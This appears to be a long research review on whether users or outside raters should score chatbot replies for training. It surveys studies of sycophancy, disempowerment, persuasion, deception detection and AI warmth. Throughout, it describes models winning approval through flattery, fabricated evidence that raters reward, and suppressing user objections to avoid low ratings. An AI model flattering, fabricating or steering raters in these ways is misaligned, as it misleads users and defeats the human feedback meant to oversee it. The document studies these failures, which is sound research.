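The team had Claude Opus 4.5 classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern also held within each subject area, so it can't be only because people rate some subjects more favorably than others.

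When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users whose actions or value judgements Claude had distorted gave ratings well below average. Some people had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

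We would expect this if people can only mark down harms they have noticed. Someone who regrets sending a text message knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy doesn't, and may be grateful to the chatbot for confirming it. But the low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and people who express regret are already likely to press thumbs-down. This method misses users who sent the message, suffered for it and never mentioned it again.

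The ratings also call for caution because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations are also unlikely to be typical users. The data show that users don't give this behaviour lower ratings on average, but that doesn't establish that they prefer it.

In a separate test of what training would reward, the team wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies, which imitates stronger optimisation, did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The reward model thus seemed roughly indifferent to disempowerment, whereas users' thumbs ratings tended to favour such replies. But Anthropic had trained the reward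 model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the difference may be due as much to those criteria as to who did the rating.

In the study, conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment more often showed signs of actual harm when users seemed attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This hints that the relationship matters, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether attachment had grown over time or led anyone to give higher ratings.

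### Why users reward agreement

Unlike these records, experiments can give similar people different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the poster or didn't. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight turns about a real quarrel from their own past.

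Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But after the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right about the quarrel and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. These effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas.

All this took at most eight messages, so it didn't require a relationship, and it didn't require a friendly tone either. The researchers wrote some replies in the style of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like style, and found no significant difference in rated quality. In another experiment, telling half the participants that the reply came from a person raised its ratings but didn't change how much it swayed them.

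People also did not seem to think they were rewarding flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions equally objective. The replies rarely stated that the user was right. When a user asked whether they had been wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, one model called the user's actions unconventional and mentioned a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Someone who takes such a reply for an impartial assessment will sincerely rate it as good.

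The comparison probably exaggerates the reward for agreement, because it had no neutral version. An earlier paper on the project, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes the instructions for the live chat. One model had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people enjoy being condemned for eight rounds, which probably lowered the second model's ratings. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and Hafner's team included a neutral version, and its participants also found the sycophantic one more helpful.

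If users don't notice flattery, a developer might try telling them about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with 2,610 people. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

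The first banner made no detectable difference. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the most explicit one also lowered the chatbot's quality rating by 0.14. But people felt just as well understood, and the banners didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people thought they were.

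People rated the chatbot slightly lower, but it influenced them about as much as before. This complicates training on user ratings, because a lower rating didn't mean less influence. The trial also doesn't show whether warned users would start to prefer an honest reply, because nobody in it got one.

### The gap between accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly.

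All four versions scored 53% or 54% on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy differed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the accuracy-first version the least respectful of the four, despite its instructions. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the one that best withstood pressure.

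That doesn't mean people preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy debates, where there was often no right answer. The accuracy-first version may also have expressed disagreement clumsily. The instructions changed tone along with agreement, and the researchers say they can't separate the two. In a second study, 198 people used the models for feedback on emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

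The sycophantic versions scored no better with users than the ordinary one, which should reassure developers slightly. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time, so there may have been little left to gain from agreeing more.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic was even more one-sided, and people rated it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, in a choice that could determine which chatbot they got.

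Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for that slant, while still picking up the facts it mentions. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it still didn't leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

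These findings are compatible with Cheng's. Her participants chose between approval and condemnation on matters that affected their self-respect, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's chose between a fairly agreeable adviser and a fawning one, often on matters such as forecasting share prices. Users may want about as much agreement as they already get. In that case, training on their average rating would eventually stop making a model more sycophantic, but the model would still be far from candid.

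Averages are less reassuring if the model can tell users apart. People prefer different amounts of agreement, and a model that adapts to each user can give them the amount they prefer. The Williams experiment suggests what happens to the few who prefer an extreme amount, and their results would barely change an average across 1,500 people.

### What users know that raters don't

User ratings do, however, contain information that nobody else has. The contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT had to guess what the customer wanted, but users know what they wanted and can run the code, cook the recipe or find out that the advice was bad. A contractor reading the original conversation would never see evidence like the angry thumbs-down from people who regretted sending Claude's messages. OpenAI still describes its thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something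 went wrong. Before withdrawing the update, it monitored user feedback from the first weekend, among other things.

Users' reactions can also predict what they will do next. Han and colleagues tested their heart-emoji reward model on ten past updates to Meta's chatbot. The rate of hearts it predicted for each update correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate, and people who gave more hearts also tended to keep using the chatbot. But this shows only that the signal predicts approval and continued use, which a flattering model would also receive. The researchers recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because alone it mainly rewards a positive tone.

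The value of a user's rating depends a good deal on what they are rating. When code fails to run, the user finds out quickly and has no reason to be polite about it. A user who asks whether they behaved badly towards their sister knows more of the facts than any outside rater, but also has the most to lose from an honest answer. In other cases the user knows less than an outside rater could. In the simulated booking conversations, the user couldn't see that the booking had failed, but a developer could have shown this to an outside rater.

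A developer could try to keep the information in users' ratings while removing most of the incentive to please users. Staff would read the conversations that users marked down, work out what went wrong and write better training examples, but the model would get no reward for a thumbs-up. This would catch failed code and messages that users regretted, but it would miss conversations that left a conspiracy theorist satisfied, because that user wouldn't mark them down.

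The timing of ratings is a harder problem. Users give most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings within moments of the reply, before they know whether the advice was good. Asking them again a month later would produce a better-informed rating, but by then they may have spent a month talking to the model, and any rapport or dependence that developed would also influence the rating.

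## Whether an onlooker judges better than the person in the conversation

Giving a transcript to a stranger keeps the user's history with the model out of the score, but it also changes who reads the content. For simplicity, the business-plan example gave the reply with fabricated evidence a score of 0.75 from both the user and the outsider. The outsider might catch the fabrication because they aren't hoping the plan will work, or miss it because only the user knows the trade well enough to see that the figures are absurd.

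Some experiments suggest that onlookers judge better than the person in the conversation, and others suggest they don't. That person's goal seems to explain much of the disagreement.

### Lies told face to face

Two studies of conversations between people found that onlookers detected deception more accurately than participants did. For *Interpersonal deception* (Buller and colleagues, 1991), 50 observers each watched two videotaped interviews in which the interviewee either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed more of what they heard than the observers did. *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon, 2003) also found that participants judged their partner's performance more leniently than onlookers did.

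Truth bias is the tendency to believe people whether or not they are telling the truth. It isn't always a handicap. Let $h$ be the share of true statements that a judge believes, $f$ the share of false ones, and $p$ the share of statements that are true. The judge's accuracy is then

$$p\,h + (1-p)(1-f).$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a participant believes 80% of true statements and 65% of false ones, while an onlooker believes 65% of true statements and 45% of false ones. If half of the statements are lies, the onlooker is right 60% of the time and the participant 57.5%. If only one in ten is a lie, the onlooker is right 64% of the time and the participant 75.5%. An experiment in which many of the statements are lies therefore favours the more suspicious judge.

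For training a chat model, though, $f$, the share of false statements a judge believes, matters more than overall accuracy. A model that can't answer a question can bluff or admit that it can't, and bluffing succeeds more often with a judge who believes 65% of false statements than with one who believes 45%. An onlooker who wrongly doubts some true answers may still be the better choice if the developer is mainly worried about bluffing.

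*Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) gives several reasons why taking part in a conversation would make people worse at detecting deception. A participant has to plan the next question and keep the conversation going while judging what the other person has just said. Talking to someone also creates a feeling of connection, and with it some willingness to believe them. The liar can watch how the listener reacts and adjust the story. Listeners sometimes help by supplying plausible explanations for gaps in the story.

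Burgoon and her co-authors had friends or strangers alternate between lying and telling the truth to a partner, either in a dialogue or in a monologue. In dialogue, liars controlled their content, fluency and demeanour better, and their partners caught fewer lies.

A person who only reads the transcript escapes some of this influence because they have no conversation to keep going and feel no connection to the speaker. But if the speaker made a lie more convincing in response to an objection, the reader sees the more convincing version too. Their one advantage there is that they can scroll up and compare it with the original.

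We can't tell from these experiments how large the advantage would be with chatbots. The liars were people speaking face to face, and the onlookers in the 1991 experiment could see and hear them. A chatbot has no voice that could waver, and its users can reread a message before they answer. Telling people to watch for deception didn't reliably help, either. After Buller and colleagues did so, observers relied on misleading vocal cues and participants on misleading facial cues. A developer who tells raters to look out for lies might likewise only make them suspicious of the wrong things.

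### Arguing with a chatbot, or reading one

Persuasion experiments address the related question of whether a model persuades people more when they can reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns. For comparison, some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written.

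With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than the message did, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, it moved them 3.60 points further, making it 52% more persuasive. The messages must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by just over 10. If a rater were in the position of someone reading the message, separating the rater from the conversation would reduce the model's persuasive effect by about 30%.

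But raters read the whole conversation, and a seven-turn conversation contains far more argument than 200 words do. The comparison changed the amount of material as well as the chance to reply, and the amount seems to matter a great deal. Across the persuasion strategies that the team tried, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with another 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, about ten extra claims would account for GPT-4o's entire advantage in conversation. (This is only a correlation between strategies, so the real effect of adding ten claims could be smaller.)

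*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it lost its whole lead over debaters whom the team had coached. The conversations had almost as many turns as before (6.4 against 6.5), so the AI could still respond to people's objections about as often. The delay may explain part of the fall.

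In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about the user, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. This suggests that much of what persuades the user is general-purpose argument, all of which a stranger reading the transcript would also see. The figure doesn't measure how much a model gains by answering objections as they come up.

Persuasive content is also not reliably accurate. The researchers' methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is as much a problem for an outside rater as for the user.

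Other researchers found no advantage for conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), Israeli participants answered five policy questions, then either discussed them with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram or read a model-written paragraph about each. Those who talked to the bot then changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who only read changed 18.4%. The researchers' statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the format made no difference, but with 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

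A medical trial, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), also found that a chatbot and a single AI message both made people more inclined to get screened, with no significant difference between them, though people chose to spend much longer with the chatbot. The researchers had tailored the single message to each person's demographic group, which made it a strong comparison.

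*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI with human persuaders, using eight results from one-off messages and four from conversations, and found no significant difference between the two formats. If conversation helps people and AI equally, this comparison would not show the benefit. Twelve results are also too few to detect a modest difference.

Hackenburg's 2025 experiments are by far the largest, so conversation probably does persuade people more than a short message. It is unclear how much of that extra persuasion a rater would avoid by only reading the conversation. To find out, researchers could show each finished conversation to a second person with similar views and measure how far that person's opinion moved. If it moved less than the participant's, the difference would come from not having taken part, since both people would have seen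 the same words.

### Who notices flattery

There is some evidence that people miss flattery in their own chats and some that strangers spot it, but the two kinds of evidence come from separate studies of different conversations.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Afterwards, half said they hadn't noticed any difference. Later interviews showed that many people had noticed something but attributed it to how they had worded their own prompts. One participant explained that when you are "so stuck in your head" with a task, you follow the same path and don't notice. A chatbot user doesn't have a face to watch or a reply to hurry, as an interviewer does, but the task still takes up their attention.

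Cheng's participants judged sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies equally objective. They were reading about themselves, and a reply that takes the reader's side in a quarrel can seem sensible to that reader.

Strangers can see flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on items such as "showed excessive flattery" and "supported A's viewpoint" (A was the user). Chatbots told to flatter and agree scored higher than those told to challenge the user, overall and on each of the scale's three parts.

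This was an easy test because the two kinds of chatbot were very different and the questions told readers what to look for. An ordinary rater has to say which reply is better, and may notice flattery without marking it down. Readers thought less of chatbots that seemed obsequious but more of ones that seemed excited to be talking, and the third part of the scale, uncritical agreement, had mixed associations. Readers who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. An outside rater may therefore penalise grovelling and still reward enthusiasm.

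A reader who has the whole record can also see how often something happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded the chats of people who had been through delusional spirals. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages, for example by calling an idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". One such remark might pass for encouragement, but someone who reads dozens of them in an afternoon will probably see a habit. The developer has to supply the full log for this, because a contractor who gets a single exchange would see only one compliment. The study did not measure how many of the remarks the users had noticed.

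However, users can catch flattery in ways that an outside reader can't. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users did this. Some knew that a piece of their own writing was mediocre, so they recognised ChatGPT's praise as inflated. One pretended to be somebody else and watched how the answer changed. Others gave the same prompt to a rival model, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. A contractor doesn't know that a user wrote an essay in ten minutes, and can't ask the model about it again under another name.

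People who write about catching a chatbot flattering them are presumably more alert than most. People can also notice sycophancy and still be swayed by it, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they put warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot. But their users were judging their own quarrels, and nobody has yet shown that an outsider who recognises flattery in a stranger's quarrel is swayed in the same way.

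### Reading somebody else's interrogation

The best evidence against the view that onlookers judge better comes from a version of the Turing test. In the usual test, an interrogator chats by text with an unseen witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment by two of them, half with human witnesses and half with machines. In what the researchers call a displaced Turing test, 109 psychology students each read 50 of the transcripts and decided whether each witness was a person or a machine.

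The interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, but the students were right only 48.6%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of its transcripts, whereas the interrogators had been about evenly split on it. The students recognized the actual humans as human only 58% of the time.

Rathi and colleagues warn that the two groups came from different populations. The interrogators had responded to recruitment on social media and may have been unusually keen. The students had 50 transcripts to read for course credit, which doesn't encourage close reading. So the 16-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of taking part in the conversation.

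The gap may not be only about the students. They identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with 85% accuracy, and the researchers report that they did about as well as the interrogators on both ELIZA and real people. They did worse mainly on the GPT-based witnesses. Poor motivation alone would probably have lowered their accuracy on every kind of witness.

Interrogators can test a suspicion as soon as they have it. If an answer seems evasive, they can press the point, change the subject without warning or ask about something that only a person in a certain town would know. They can also see how long the witness takes to reply. Readers see only the answers to someone else's questions, and if that person never asked the revealing one, rereading won't help. Readers and interrogators agreed on only 55% of the transcripts, barely more than chance, so they weren't making the same mistakes.

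The students were less accurate on longer transcripts, which is odd if more text means more evidence. Rathi's team suspect this is because the interrogators could end a conversation early and may have done so once the witness revealed what it was, so the short transcripts would contain the best clues. Something similar could happen with chatbot transcripts. When a user notices an obvious mistake and gives up, the outside rater gets a short transcript with the mistake near the end. If the user misses it, the conversation continues, and the rater has to judge a longer transcript with fewer clues to the mistake.

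GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did no better than the students at judging the transcripts. GPT-4 judged 36.4% of them correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 31.4% correctly, though neither rate differed significantly from the students'.

Taking part in the conversation made people worse judges in the deception studies and better judges in the displaced Turing test, but the participants had different jobs. The interviewers in the deception studies had to keep a conversation going, while the interrogators in the Turing test only had to expose the witness. Taking part probably helps people who use it to ask hard questions and hurts those who are busy with something else.

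Most chatbot users are more like the interviewers. Someone who wants help with a tax form isn't trying to trip the model up, so they make little use of their chance to interrogate it. On this evidence, replacing ordinary users with readers loses much less than replacing professional testers would.

### Do users and strangers give the same scores?

Several teams have asked users and outsiders to rate the same chatbot conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots. People acted out an emotional situation with each chatbot and then rated it for qualities such as politeness, empathy and likability. Three other workers later read each set of conversations and rated them in the same way.

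For individual conversations, the correlation between the users' scores and the readers' was only 0.32. Users rated conversations about happy situations differently from those about sad ones, but the readers' scores showed no such difference. The readers' scores also distinguished only one chatbot from the rest.

The readers barely agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where chance is 0. This matters for the 0.32, because noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. If single readers agree at a level $\alpha$, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of roughly

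$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha},$$

and noise shrinks the true correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. With three readers and $\alpha = 0.11$, the reliability is 0.27 and the factor is 0.52. A correlation of 0.32 would then correspond to about 0.6 between the users' scores and what a very large panel of readers would say on average. Ten readers per conversation should raise the observed figure to about 0.46.

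This arithmetic is rough, but another of the study's results fits it. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, rated the same transcripts, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the users'. So a fair amount of what users thought was visible in the text, and single human readers were bad at picking it up. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot also helps. The readers' average scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the users', although the rank orders matched less well (0.61, which could be chance with so few chatbots).

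Training a reward model on many thousands of comparisons would average out most of the noise in the readers' judgments. But if the readers all differ from users in the same way, averaging would not remove that difference.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had people chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rate how much they liked the conversation and how closely the model's style matched their own. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in informational ones. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations, with instructions to answer as if they were the user. Their ratings of style match had no clear relationship to the users' own and only a weak one to how much the users had liked the conversations.

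In one example, a user who was excited about moving out west rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the three outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. Whatever the user disliked wasn't apparent from the text, or at least the outsiders didn't notice it.

A model may please a user by mirroring their way of talking, but outsiders would give it little credit for that when scoring it. This helps a developer who is worried about influence. The same insensitivity means outsiders would also fail to notice when a user had good reason to find a model grating.

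Agreement among outsiders was low here too, below 0.25 on every question. The researchers suggest that questions about preference and style depend on personal taste, and that readers of a 20-message conversation may have based their scores on different parts of it. Agreement was higher in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), where outsiders who rated conversations with recommendation chatbots averaged 0.436, compared with 0.327 on the same questions in an older dataset. Recommending a film is a more clearly defined task than sounding sympathetic, so it may be easier to agree on whether a chatbot did it well.

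Even when outside raters are consistent, their scores for different qualities may not measure those qualities separately. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a strong halo effect in ratings of static transcripts. People scored qualities such as satisfaction, trust and rapport separately, but many of those scores reflected a single impression of overall quality. A developer couldn't use scores like these to separate helpfulness from rapport. The researchers recommend using several raters per conversation and fewer rating categories.

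*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech translation rather than chatbots, found no significant difference between first-hand and second-hand ratings. English speakers read a message aloud, a system translated it into Portuguese, and six days later, on average, the speakers rated how usable the translation was. About a fifth of the speakers dropped out before the rating stage, so the team recruited replacements, who gave the second-hand ratings by scoring translations of messages that other people had recorded.

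This result is expected if taking part matters only when it brings some knowledge, stake or attachment. The original speakers had read out a text the researchers gave them. They usually knew nothing about the exchange that their replacements couldn't also see, and neither group spoke Portuguese. Learning how the exchange had gone affected scores more than having taken part in it. After speakers saw a bilingual checker's assessment and how well the recipient had understood the message, their average scores fell by 0.19 to 0.40 points out of five, depending on the group.

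All of these comparisons are limited because nobody knew the right score. Svikhnushina and Pu treat the user's rating as the standard and conclude that developers should prefer it. That must be right if the aim is to find out whether people enjoyed a chatbot. But if users overrate a chatbot that flatters them, a rater who agrees with them perfectly overrates it too. A weak correlation shows that separation changes the reward, but not whether it improves it.

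### Matching the judge to the question

The answer depends on what the developer wants to find out.

| Question | Better judge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model take the user's side too readily? | An onlooker, with instructions to look for it | Has no stake in the answer and no task competing for attention |
| Did the advice fit the user's circumstances, and did it work? | The user, ideally after trying it | Knows facts that never entered the conversation |
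| Does the model crack under questioning? | A tester who converses with it | Can choose the next question |
| Is a specialised claim true? | Whoever has the expertise or the sources | Neither seat in the conversation supplies them |
| Was one particular chat pleasant? | The user | Single readers are very noisy |
| Which of several models do people enjoy more? | Users, or many onlookers averaged together | The noise shrinks with numbers |

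Developers can also combine the two perspectives. An outside rater could read the transcript and then ask the model a few questions, which would give the rater some of the interrogator's advantage without months of contact. The user could add a short note on what they already knew and what they were trying to do. But the model can adapt to a rater who asks questions, and the user's note may pass on an overly favorable view of the conversation.

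An AI can still influence raters through the content of what it writes when the raters are not its users, as Wen's experiment showed with raters who had never talked to the model. But the evidence suggests that the same words affect a rater and a user differently.

Like compliments, reassurance and a familiar style lose force when a stranger reads them, because the stranger doesn't share the user's worry or find the style familiar. But some false statements become safer for the model to use. The user could reject a false claim about their own field, company or family at once, while a contractor with no way of knowing it was false could accept it. In the business-plan example, fabricated evidence would then score less than 0.75 with a knowledgeable user and still score 0.75 with the outsider, so separation would make fabrication relatively more rewarding.

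## How effects on the user still reach a separate rater

Separating raters from users removed the delayed term from the earlier formula, but only because the formula held the later transcripts fixed. A user who has grown fond of a model writes different messages to it, and the rater reads them. Let $c_k'$ be the transcript that session $k$ would have produced if the model had given the plain reply in session 0. With an outside rater, whose state $j_k$ is the same either way, the first reply earns

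$$R(y_0) = V(c_0, j_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\big[V(c_k, j_k) - V(c_k', j_k)\big].$$

Each bracket now compares two transcripts instead of two states of the judge. A bracket is zero if the user's changed feelings don't change the text, or if the rater ignores those changes.

### Thanks in the transcript

Suppose the user in the business-plan example answers the flattering reply with "Thank you, this is exactly what I needed." The rater might reasonably take this as a sign that the reply was good, since the user knows the business and the rater doesn't. If visible gratitude adds 0.10 to the outsider's score, the flattering reply rises from 0.55 to 0.65, above the honest reply's 0.60. Fabrication still scores highest, at 0.75, and may get thanks too. The honest reply might also earn some thanks, so the flattering reply scores higher than the honest one only if the user's reaction adds over 0.05 more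 to its score. The same 0.10 could also build up at 0.01 per session if the user wrote slightly warmer messages in each of the next ten sessions and the episode covered them all.

In the nearest experiment, a study of persuasion titled *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the chat and appeared to be another target of the advice. Yuu began by raising doubts. It accepted the advice in the third of five turns with some participants and never accepted it with others.

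Participants who saw Yuu give in rated the persuader 0.37 to 0.40 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw it hold out. Their own acceptance also jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. But none of these groups rated the persuader significantly differently from people who had chatted without Yuu. The clearest difference from that group was that people who watched Yuu resist to the end improved their intentions about eating by 0.36 points less. If raters react similarly, a visible objection may lower a reply's rating more than visible thanks would raise it, and a model could get higher ratings simply by keeping users from objecting.

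A live chat between three parties is only loosely like rating a transcript. The persuader was trying to change the participants' own habits, which they had just admitted were poor, whereas a rater's diet isn't under discussion. Sasaki and Inaba had also given everyone practice in spotting whether Yuu had accepted an argument, which drew attention to what they were varying. When Yuu gave in, five turns of small talk with it beforehand raised the change in people's intentions by 0.43 points, but a rater never chats with the user. On the other hand, participants knew that Yuu was software, and a real person's relief might move a rater more.

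Users rarely praise the AI in ordinary use. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request, with some clarification or correction. That limits how much gratitude can affect the scores now, though training that rewarded gratitude would presumably make it more common.

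A rater can see the user's reaction to a reply only if the transcript continues past that reply. In the InstructGPT project, contractors compared candidate replies before anyone had answered them, so there was no reaction to see. If the user had thanked the AI for an earlier reply, those thanks would have appeared before every candidate and mostly cancelled out in the comparison. Raters who score whole conversations can see users' reactions, but a developer can prevent this by ending each transcript at the reply being rated.

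But the user's reaction is also evidence of how good a reply was. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found that annotators who couldn't see the user's next message tended to overrate the system's reply. They also give two versions of a dialogue in which someone asks a restaurant service for Eritrean food and the system asks them to confirm "any kind of food". A paid test user says yes. A real user, who wants dinner, objects and explains what Eritrean food is like. The objection shows a rater that the system misunderstood the request, while the paid user's "yes" would mislead them.

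A developer could therefore hide users' thanks from the rater and keep their corrections. This would stop gratitude from raising a score, but a model could still score higher by preventing complaints, as the booking assistant in the Williams experiment did when it talked users out of travelling.

### Warmth that a stranger can read

A rater can reward friendliness without having any relationship with the model, because a single reply can be warm. Using separate raters removes the user's attachment from the reward, but if those raters like the behaviour that causes attachment, the direct term, $V(c_0, j_0)$, still rewards that behaviour, and users become attached as a side effect. This could help explain why models have become more relationship-seeking since 2023, even though hired raters supply many of the ratings.

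People seem to like AI sympathy even when it is addressed to someone else. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of somebody's good or bad experience, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In the third experiment, where the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, readers rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of five for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. On average, readers chose GPT-4's reply 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written which, and 62% when they did. Raters who train chat models know they are reading a machine's replies, so the 62% figure is more relevant to them.

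However, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, a 2026 study of relationship advice, found that people preferred the AI's advice whichever label it carried. In medicine, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them raters found chatbots significantly more empathetic than the professionals. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Length may again explain some of this difference. In one of the reviewed studies, on plastic surgery (Soroudi, 2024), ChatGPT's full answers scored higher on empathy than the professionals' answers, but its brief answers did not score significantly higher.

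The outside raters in one study liked a narrow kind of supportive reply rather than relationship-building in general. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analyzed six language models' replies to people seeking support on Reddit. In the part of the study where raters scored empathy, the models averaged about 4.2 and the human writers 3.7. Nearly every AI reply restated what the person had said and assured them that their feelings made sense, then usually moved on to advice or information. One such template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies by the first three models.

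Those three models' replies never included a claim to personal experience, and at most 11% of them asked a question. Kirk's relationship-seeking Llama, which made people want to say goodbye to it, did claim to have feelings and experiences. The readers' scores therefore show that strangers reward validation, but not whether they would also reward claims of feeling such as "I've been looking forward to hearing from you."

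There is weak evidence that a rater may come to like a chatbot by reading its conversation with someone else. In the experiments by Rehani and colleagues, the more excited a chatbot seemed to be talking to another person, the higher readers scored it for social attraction, which covers statements such as "I think B could be a friend of mine", where B is the chatbot. The correlation was only about 0.3, and readers who liked a chatbot for other reasons may also have seen it as more excited.

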